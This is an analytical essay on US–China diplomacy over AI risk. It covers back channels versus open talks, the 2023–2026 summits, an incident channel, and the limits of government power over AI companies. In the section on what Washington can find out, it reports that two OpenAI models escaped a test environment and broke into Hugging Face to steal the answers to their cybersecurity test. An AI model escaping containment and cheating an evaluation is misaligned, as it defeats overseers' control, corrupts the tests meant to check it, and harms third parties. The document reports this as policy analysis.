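### Talks about testing, with the developers' help

Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who convenes Track Two meetings between American and Chinese AI experts, made the case for talks on testing the day before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he argues that it has become possible to discuss the subject since the failed Geneva meeting of 2024. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic,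 said the lab's results resembled his company's.

Singer compares testing a model to crash-testing a car, but says it is harder because developers keep updating a model after release and users keep finding new things it can do. Tests in both countries are new and mostly lack common standards. He suggests that the two sides begin with methods, such as how to organise a "red team", a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that the company can fix the fault before release.

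Singer thinks neither side should explain the prompts it uses to get sensitive data out of a model, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could help someone cause harm. An official may not know whether a particular detail is safe to share. That is one reason Singer wants the frontier developers involved, though he warns that they have their own interests. A secret envoy would have to either consult the companies, and so let more people know about the talks, or leave them out and risk giving something away without noticing.

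Singer also says that Washington should reject any deal that trades chips for safety, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would likewise keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. They want a modest exchange of technical practice without negotiation, and delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips".

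These writers would rule out trading chips for cooperation on testing, the bargain for which secrecy is most useful. Whether they are right depends on whether China would cooperate on testing for its own sake. If it would, the two sides could compare methods openly, since neither would be conceding anything. If Beijing will open up its testing only in return for chips, open talks will stall where an envoy might have offered them in private.

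The evidence is mixed. Thorbecke cites figures from Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China, showing that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of China's ten leading developers published safety results alongside any model in the past year. Mark Beall, an American who visited Shanghai and Beijing in May for unofficial talks, wrote in Townhall (2026) that his Chinese counterparts all raised the same complaints in the same order: export controls, limits on renting computing power remotely, and blacklists of Chinese companies. They then asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk.

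Secrecy also keeps the talks from people whose behaviour they are supposed to change. Thorbecke thinks each side should see enough of the other's fears and precautions that suspicion does not become an excuse for recklessness. She quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who warns that without this visibility, leaders will assume the other side is sacrificing safety to win. Envoys could inform the two leaders privately, but the executives and investors who say they must hurry because China won't slow down would still be guessing. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress argued that important groups may not take up the idea of pacing AI development until one or both governments call it a priority, or at least a possibility. Laboratories can't respond to such a statement if it is made only in secret.

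Legislators are in a similar position. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, told Semafor in May that he did not oppose AI talks with China but would want to know more details. A president would need votes like his to turn a promise about testing into law, but if the talks went through a secret channel, he would learn nothing about them until the bargain was done.

### The Manchester Compact

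The most open proposal so far comes from Britain, which will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes both the United States and China. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he would use the post to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants countries to agree on four guardrails:

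- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and planned to call OpenAI's. In September, when the plan was at an earlier stage, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker.

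This process is almost the opposite of Kissinger's. Its aims are public before negotiations begin, companies are involved from the start, and governments that would have had only a few minutes' warning in 1971 can help write the text. Some of the safeguards Singer has in mind, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, would need this wider participation anyway, because they have to work everywhere.

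A weakness of wide agreements is that they tend to be vague. G20 leaders work by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing can weaken wording it dislikes, and the wording on independent checks of developers is an obvious candidate. The British announcement names three Western AI companies and no Chinese one. Unless the United States and China first reach some understanding of their own about checks, the compact may become a statement of principle that each interprets as it likes.

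Quiet preparation could help at that stage. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe their meetings in Shanghai and Beijing as preparatory work, in which they tested frameworks and looked for common ground, and say that serious dialogue needs this kind of foundation. But the meetings were unofficial and Kelly and Beall wrote about them the same week, so the example doesn't prove that a secret back channel would work. The 1971 arms talks are a closer precedent, since Kissinger and Dobrynin settled the order of business in secret and the delegations did the rest in acknowledged talks. The objections about staff, companies and legislators are strong against an agreement that stays secret but much weaker against a secret beginning, provided that someone tells the official negotiators in good time. Nobody had told Smith in time, which is why he was confused on Semenov's boat.

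### Why some want no bargain

The other camp worries less about who takes part in talks than about Beijing using a bargain to catch up with the United States. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls for the Biden administration, believes China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions. He told reporters that a narrow safety dialogue should be paired with tighter controls that "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible", so that Washington can choose its own rules and then press China to adopt them. The news site Domino Theory reported in May that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also sees the lead as leverage. He doubted that the two governments would be having the same discussions if China had the same lead.

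Anthropic gives a safety argument for the same policy. It says that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush out products with less testing, and both governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also stands to gain commercially from controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Critics of this view disagree with each other about what to do. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, replied to Anthropic that publicly blaming Chinese progress on loopholes and illicit copying will make technical safety talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research body, would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact, since the controls did not stop China from building powerful AI. A lead in AI also does little against the dangers that most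 worry both governments, because a criminal can use a Chinese model to attack an American bank whichever country is ahead.

A country can want to win the AI race and still talk to its rival. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, accept that neither side is ready to slow down but think the two countries still have plenty to discuss. Beall, who calls himself a sceptic of broad cooperation, wants a "competition floor", a minimum level of safety that neither country falls below, while America accelerates above it. The two countries would still have to negotiate some kind of agreement to set that floor.

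The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns against signing any agreement, citing two treaties that went wrong. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, and the others had planned their fleets around those limits for years when Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. In 1972 governments agreed to ban biological weapons, and the Soviet Union then secretly built one of the largest such programmes ever. AI has no equivalent of battleship tonnage to count, and a research programme that obeys a treaty may look just like one that breaks it. The think tank welcomes dialogue, crisis lines and voluntary norms, but fears that talks will drift into binding limits that only one side keeps, especially with the Treasury in charge and pressure for a summit to produce results.

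The biological case is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, so the treaty did not make the United States give up weapons it would otherwise have kept. The general worry about broken promises still stands, and it applies even more to secret bargains, because the journalists, allies and rival politicians who might notice a government breaking a published promise usually won't know that a secret one exists.

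Another objection to talks is the risk of theft. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. But distillation, which Bessent calls theft, requires only a model's answers, and a company can collect those whether or not diplomats meet. Talks would add the risk that an expert reveals too much, which Singer's limits are meant to address. A secret channel has a small advantage here because two political envoys know few trade secrets.

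The remaining doubts stem from past disappointments. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) collects short comments that fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis made just before the September summit. James Lewis says none of China's earlier commitments have "particularly come to fruition", and Elly Rostoum considers the 2015 agreement between the two countries to stop hacking each other pretty much gone. Kevin Allison (not the Allison who wrote with Kissinger) thinks the two governments mean different things by "risk", since Beijing cares above all about protecting the Communist Party. He expected a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks at best. The summit produced something close to that, which supports the sceptics.

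Their colleague Emily Otto disagrees about the shared interest. She argues that either country would try frantically to stop an AI system that began improving itself and took its instructions in some catastrophic direction, and that the Chinese Communist Party has as much to fear from an AI it can't control as anyone else.

Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler favour talks in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They expect critics to say that any agreement would bind the United States more tightly than China, and they grant that Beijing's record, including on the 2015 deal, is a reason for vigilance. But Washington has already published principles for military AI, which 54 other countries support, so its diplomats would be pressing China towards standards that American forces already accept. Talks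 would also let each side ask what happens when an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, or when one country's drone ship hits the other's.

They add that if China walks out or grandstands, Washington will look like the responsible side. A secret channel can't provide that benefit, because outsiders don't see what happens in it.

Beijing has sceptics too, so some distrust of an American offer is likely there, no matter how privately an envoy delivers it. Thorbecke reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. In July Xi said that AI must always stay under human control, and in the same remarks he opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

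Even so, some former officials in Chow's article value talks for what they reveal about Chinese AI. One is Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Learning from talks doesn't require trust, because a government can learn from what the other side asks about, whom it sends and which questions it avoids. But Chu also spoke of exploiting the vulnerabilities that talks reveal, and Chinese officials who hear that will tell their delegates to say less. Experts are likely to notice more in such a meeting than an envoy would, as Kissinger's trouble with submarine missiles suggests.

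## What US–China talks on AI have delivered since 2023

Since 2023, Washington and Beijing have held both unannounced and publicized meetings on AI and taken up ideas from unofficial experts, so experience can settle part of the argument over secrecy. After most of these meetings, each government published its own summary, called a readout. Comparing the two helps separate what both sides accepted from what one side hoped for.

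### From Vienna to Lima

In February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing, an American fighter shot the balloon down, and high-level contact nearly stopped. Sullivan restarted it by meeting Wang Yi, then the Communist Party's most senior diplomat, in Vienna on 10 and 11 May. The two governments said nothing about the meeting until it was over. They then called it a "strategic channel" and agreed to keep using it. The two men met again in Malta that September and in Bangkok in January 2024.

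Sullivan's meetings are the closest known parallel to Kissinger's talks with Zhou, but the resemblance is limited. Sullivan held Kissinger's old post and had the president's confidence. Unlike Kissinger, he did not hide the talks from his own secretary of state, and the public learned of them almost at once. They were quiet official talks, mostly about subjects other than AI, and neither government mentioned AI in its public account of the Vienna meeting.

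AI became a separate subject of US–China talks on 15 November 2023, when Biden and Xi met at Woodside and agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced systems. This was a small step for both countries, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit two weeks earlier. In it, 28 countries and the European Union promised to work together on the dangers of frontier AI. Sullivan and Wang later agreed in Bangkok to hold the talks in the spring. Newspapers had reported before Woodside that Biden and Xi would also pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons, but they did not do so until a year later.

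The talks, which both governments had announced beforehand, took place behind closed doors in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials had already told reporters that they expected no joint statement and that US technology controls were not up for negotiation. Afterwards the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two governments set no date for a second round. Ryan Hass, a China specialist at Brookings who once worked in the White House, has called the meeting "shambolic".

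MacCarthy and Schonander blame the choice of delegates. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, to discuss how the technology fails. China sent political and foreign policy officials, whose job was to defend their country's position.

It is not clear that more secrecy would have helped. Sullivan and Wang had arranged the meeting over a private line, and the delegations still arrived with different purposes. But publicity did some harm, because each side had a public position to defend before the talks opened, and Stasavage expects negotiators to posture in that situation.

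Six months later the leaders made more progress. Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their readouts in nearly the same words.

Shanahan may be partly right that years of Track Two talks made the pledge possible, but the idea was already public. Washington had published the same rule for its own forces in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to match it. The unofficial meetings probably helped mainly by making the idea familiar in Beijing and showing that it was not a trap.

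The pledge also required little of either government. The leaders did not define "control" or provide for verification, and neither government was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles. Biden left office two months later, before any second round of the Geneva talks had taken place.

### The trade negotiators take over

In the spring of 2026, governments became alarmed by Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. American and Chinese officials quietly discussed whether to put AI on the agenda for Trump's mid-May visit to Beijing, and newspapers soon reported the discussions.

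On 19 May, after Trump's visit to Beijing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo was answering a journalist's question and gave no date, participants or agenda. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, for which Stanford University's DigiChina project asked specialists to assess the summit, described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

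Diplomats and science officials shaped the talks of 2023–24, but the two countries' trade negotiators were mainly coordinating the restart, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. After many rounds of bargaining over tariffs, the trade teams already met often and knew each other, and their channel was more stable than any other. The analysis predicted that AI talks would therefore lean towards trade matters, including export controls.

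Bessent led the American side, and his counterpart was He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. Both had influence with their leaders, and their negotiation was ongoing, so either could raise a new subject without calling a special meeting. That gave them some of the advantages of a back channel, although the press knew when and where they met.

On 7 September an AFP reporter asked China's foreign ministry to confirm that AI talks would take place within weeks. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied only that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix, in *Will China and the US Soon Hold AI Talks?* (2026). The next day three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. China responded to the accusation and still attended the talks.

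### One September agreement in two versions

The talks opened on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. He told reporters about the proposal the same day, presenting it as a step towards transparency between the world's two leading AI powers and as much looser than a treaty.

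The trade teams ran the AI talks, as the Fudan analysis had described, but Washington kept out the trade issue that mattered most to Beijing. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that the talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad". Xinhua listed AI among the subjects but did not mention Bessent's proposal.

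Four days later, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson in Beijing said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI, within the trade consultations, as Qin (2026) reports in *China and the US Held Their First Dialogue on AI*. That description leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva. Beijing was treating the new dialogue as a fresh start with different people in charge.

The Chinese site Huxiu, in *What Exactly Did China and the US Discuss on AI?* (2026), offers a more dramatic origin for the incident channel: an American near-miss that spring, which CNN reported on 18 September. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread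 the report and found it did not hold up. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

Huxiu's commentator points out that the talks began two days after CNN's story appeared, but concedes that neither government has connected the two. The dates do not support a strong link. Reporters were asking about September AI talks eleven days before CNN published, and Japan's Nikkei had already reported that Washington meant to raise AI-directed cyberattacks. But the near-miss had happened months earlier, so American officials could have had it in mind before the public heard of it. It is still a good example of what an incident channel is for. One call could have established what the ship was carrying, if Washington had been willing to admit why it was asking and Beijing had been willing to answer truthfully.

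Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Kelly and colleagues note that US officials had announced the plan for an incident line before the leaders met, so the summit's main result on AI was a proposal Bessent had made public earlier that week. China accepted it within five days of the Manhattan talks.

The White House published its account on the Friday evening, and Beijing published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two texts side by side. Each is three sentences long, and they match almost clause for clause, so officials must have negotiated the wording.

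| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one, for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one, for "AI incidents" |

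Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House said that he and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists China's account of the results, uses "AI" throughout. If the two leaders did agree on the term, only Trump has used it. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that each government will report an understanding that the other does not repeat. This problem became more serious in November.

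Bessent's proposal set a threshold, the national security event, but both published texts refer only to incidents. Huxiu's commentator says that the hard question is who decides whether an incident is serious, and that Beijing wants a reciprocal rule so that Washington can't set the threshold alone. Neither text mentions laboratories, although Nikkei had reported that the American side would ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Xinhua listed this agreement after the numbered list, with the search for the remains of missing American servicemen.

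CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the analysts it consulted valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from growing. Experts in Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) were similarly hopeful about narrow subjects such as cybersecurity.

### Shenzhen

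The next exchange was due in November, but for weeks no one would give a date. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She suggested asking the responsible Chinese department but did not name it, according to *When Will the China–US AI Dialogue First Meet?* on the financial site Wallstreetcn.

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, when he told a National Committee on US–China Relations dinner in New York that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said the dialogue would also help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's ambassador,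 Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner in general terms about widening cooperation in trade, science and culture and managing differences, according to Phoenix's *Bessent: US to Consult China on "Super Intelligence" in Shenzhen* (2026).

A week later, the incident channel still existed only as an agreement. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

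Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The meeting lasted an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). It had to cover farm exports, tariffs, Iran and Taiwan as well as AI, so there can't have been much time for any of them. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip export controls again, this time also limiting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

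There are three differing accounts of what the leaders agreed about AI. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Accepting minimum guardrails was still some movement, since in September he had been reluctant to add any for fear of losing the American lead.

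Bessent went further, telling CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both statements, which are different commitments. The first would bar a drone from choosing and striking even a single target without a person involved, while the second would allow it as long as a person launched the operation. Both countries' armed forces are developing weapons whose permitted use would depend on which commitment applies.

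Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published by Xinhua, gives the Chinese account. According to the article, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump named super intelligence as an area for closer cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The article does not mention military decisions. It does report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which may cover AI.

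Both governments published the nuclear pledge made in Lima in 2024, so readers in either country could hold both leaders to it. The Shenzhen understanding, by contrast, rests on one television interview with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He may have accurately described something Xi accepted in conversation, or he may have taken Xi's usual sentence about human control and applied it to weapons. Neither government appears to have published a text that would show which.

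Neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the AI dialogue. The officials who travelled to Shenzhen may have counted their conversations there as the exchange, or the session may have been postponed. The two sides may also have met without saying so, which would make it another case of quiet official talks. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

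### Which results needed secrecy

A result needed secrecy if one government made a concession for it that it could not have made publicly. Kissinger's assurances to Zhou about Taiwan are an example. A result needed only private preparation if officials or experts had to work on it in private but could have acknowledged that they were meeting. Some results would probably have come anyway, because both governments had already taken the same position in public.

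The test cannot assess a secret back channel that is working well, because it leaves nothing to examine. Someone may be carrying messages about AI between Trump and Xi now. The results below are limited to those that the two governments have acknowledged, and the judgements in the last column are estimates of what would have happened otherwise.

| Result | How the two sides reached it | What is missing | What it needed |
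|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to hold AI talks, Woodside, 2023 | Quiet official talks, then a summit | An agreed purpose for the talks | Would probably have come anyway |
| Human control of nuclear use, Lima, 2024 | Track Two talks and a public American appeal, then a summit | Verification | Preparation |
| AI dialogue, May to September 2026 | Announced trade talks and two summits | A confirmed session since September | Would probably have come anyway |
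| AI incident channel, September 2026 | A proposal that Bessent made public at once | Staff, a threshold, a start date | Preparation |
| Humans in military decisions, Shenzhen, 2026 | A conversation between the leaders | A text, and Chinese confirmation | Unclear until Beijing confirms it |

The meeting that secrecy most plausibly helped took place in Vienna in May 2023, and the table omits it because it was not about AI. Announcing it in advance, so soon after the Chinese balloon incident, would have invited Congress to attack it and given Beijing a reason to cancel. Saying nothing for two days let the meeting happen. It helped reopen the relationship, which made the Woodside summit and then the first AI talks possible. But Blinken held announced talks in Beijing that June, so the secrecy may have gained only weeks.

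The AI part of the Woodside summit owed less to secrecy. Both governments had already signed up to cooperation on frontier risks at Bletchley Park, and a promise to talk carries little political risk for a leader. Secrecy also mattered less for the 2026 dialogue, which the governments agreed on in May and again in September, and scheduled for November. They announced this modest step three times, which suggests that neither leader feared the publicity.

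The incident channel is the clearest evidence against the need for secrecy. Bessent made his proposal to the Chinese and described it to reporters on the same day, which gave up any deniability, and Beijing still agreed within the week. Pruitt and Stasavage would expect a government to resist an offer if others could see it accept. China probably accepted this one because the channel is reciprocal and commits it to nothing specific. Some private groundwork is likely, since the two sides acknowledged being in communication two weeks before, but that would be ordinary preparation.

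The nuclear pledge is harder to count as evidence for or against secret channels. If Shanahan is right, China needed years of unofficial discussion before it would accept a sentence that Washington had already published. Those discussions were not secret, but they were long-running and the same people kept taking part.

There is no record of a deal trading chips for testing, the one result that secrecy might have produced. Publicity only partly explains this, because Washington already openly sells China some advanced chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers could still get licences for the H200, the second tier of the American company Nvidia's AI chips, but that few were ordering it because China was trying to build its own. If that is true, a president can offer chips publicly without serious political damage, at least chips of that grade, and Beijing may not want them enough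 to open its laboratories in return. An envoy would have to offer something better than the H200 while the administration is tightening export controls.

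## Whether governments can bargain over technology that private firms hold

A president can grant or refuse a chip licence himself. But only companies can do most of the other things that Washington and Beijing might want from each other on AI, such as testing models carefully or delaying the building of a dangerous one. An envoy who offers these things must know what the companies have, be authorised to promise on their behalf, and have some way to hold them to the promise.

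In 1971, it was fairly easy for the US government to bargain over missiles because it controlled them. Boeing built the Minuteman, but the US Air Force ordered it, owned it and knew where each one was. The United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and no plans for more, so Nixon could keep a promise to start no new sites by ordering none. Kissinger's trouble with submarine missiles showed that an envoy could still be poorly informed, but the facts he lacked were available elsewhere in the government. Private companies often hold the facts an envoy would need about AI.

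### What Washington can find out

Companies hold models stronger than the ones they sell. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Mythos because of its hacking abilities. Ball and Frazier (2026) recount in *Kicking the Tires* that the company gave access to a group of private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, work that would take a person about 20 hours.

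In that case the company told the government what it had, but in July outsiders were the first to notice a problem. Two OpenAI models, one of them a more capable, unreleased system, escaped from a closed test environment onto the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. An envoy who asked OpenAI during those days whether anything had gone wrong might have received a sincere but false answer.

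Washington examines unreleased models mainly through a voluntary review. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The timetable depends on a planned release, so a company need never submit a model it does not plan to release. OpenAI, for example, said it had never intended to release the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

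The review is also narrow. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A model unusually good at designing pathogens, or at building better AI systems, might not qualify. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported that Meta was still outside the scheme in late June and that the White House was pressing it to join. Officials settled the detailed terms in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how much the companies hand over.

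Some states require more of AI developers than Washington does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. They must also regularly send that office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, information of a kind the federal review can miss. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies its law could shape AI rules elsewhere in the country and abroad.

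All of these reports go to state officials. A presidential envoy would have to request them from California, and the state's government might ask why. The reports also describe incidents and risks, so the envoy would not learn from them what a company plans to train next year.

This would be the easiest of the three tests to pass. President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Trump withdrew the order in 2025. A president could try the same law again or ask the companies for the information, since most of them want to stay on good terms with the White House.

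### What Washington can order

Making a promise on the companies' behalf is harder, because no federal law clearly lets the president stop a company from training a model. The table lists the main powers as of December 2026.

| Power | Where it stands | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | The Commerce Department used one against Anthropic in June; lawyers doubt its basis | No, though it can cut off foreign customers and staff |
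| Model review | Voluntary | No |
| September accord on audits and controls | Voluntary; six companies signed | No |
| Defense Production Act | Covers defence orders and information; needs periodic renewal | Probably not |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Covers dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Probably not |
| State laws | Require safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits | No |
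| Bills in Congress | Bipartisan Senate talks stalled in September | No; one draft would let Washington block unsafe models |

The export-control letter is the strongest tool the government has used. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model. The government said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

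The letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells a single company in confidence that it needs a licence. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law covers remote access to a model. Someone who types a question into a chatbot never sees the model's weights or code, and the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

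Anthropic's models came back after several weeks, while OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. So the government can hold up a release, whatever the courts eventually decide about its methods. Stopping a training run this way would be harder, because a company training a model on its own premises isn't exporting anything. But the June order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and a similar letter about a model in training could slow the work by removing some of the researchers. Rozenshtein warns that those researchers may be the people a company needs to fix whatever worries the government.

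Emergency powers offer less authority. Ball and Frazier conclude that the president would struggle to justify compulsory vetting under the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote to make factories fill military orders. Lawfare calls the legal analysis "genuinely complicated" and says the answer depends on exactly what the government demands. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions, lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners in an emergency. But it exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

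Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan for audits and internal controls after meeting with Trump in September. Under dates the White House added in December, each company is to hire an external auditor and form a team to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and should have minimum standards for its safety controls by the end of January. The plan remains voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. It also doesn't limit what the companies build.

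Congress could give the government the power it lacks. In September, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Individual senators had three other proposals: a "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. None of the three had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). By the end of the month, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

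A president who can't lawfully order something may still get it by threatening companies, because they depend on government contracts and approvals. Anthropic had already been through a long fight with the Pentagon when the June letter arrived. This pressure works, but it is conspicuous. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described alarm among developers and their customers, and Anthropic's users found out about the order because their software stopped working. If Washington had made Beijing a secret promise and then used such a letter to force a company to comply, people would ask why it had been sent.

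Chinese officials saw the same episode and could reasonably conclude that the White House can switch off American models when it likes. If an American envoy later said that the president had no power to control a company, they could reasonably suspect bad faith.

### What Beijing can order

China's written powers are broader but also have gaps. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their model with the Cyberspace Administration before offering a chatbot or similar service to the public. Organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the Chinese public are exempt, so a Chinese laboratory can leave an unreleased model unregistered, much as an American one can avoid review. The checks also don't cover changes made after release, as Hajdari (2026) notes in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*.

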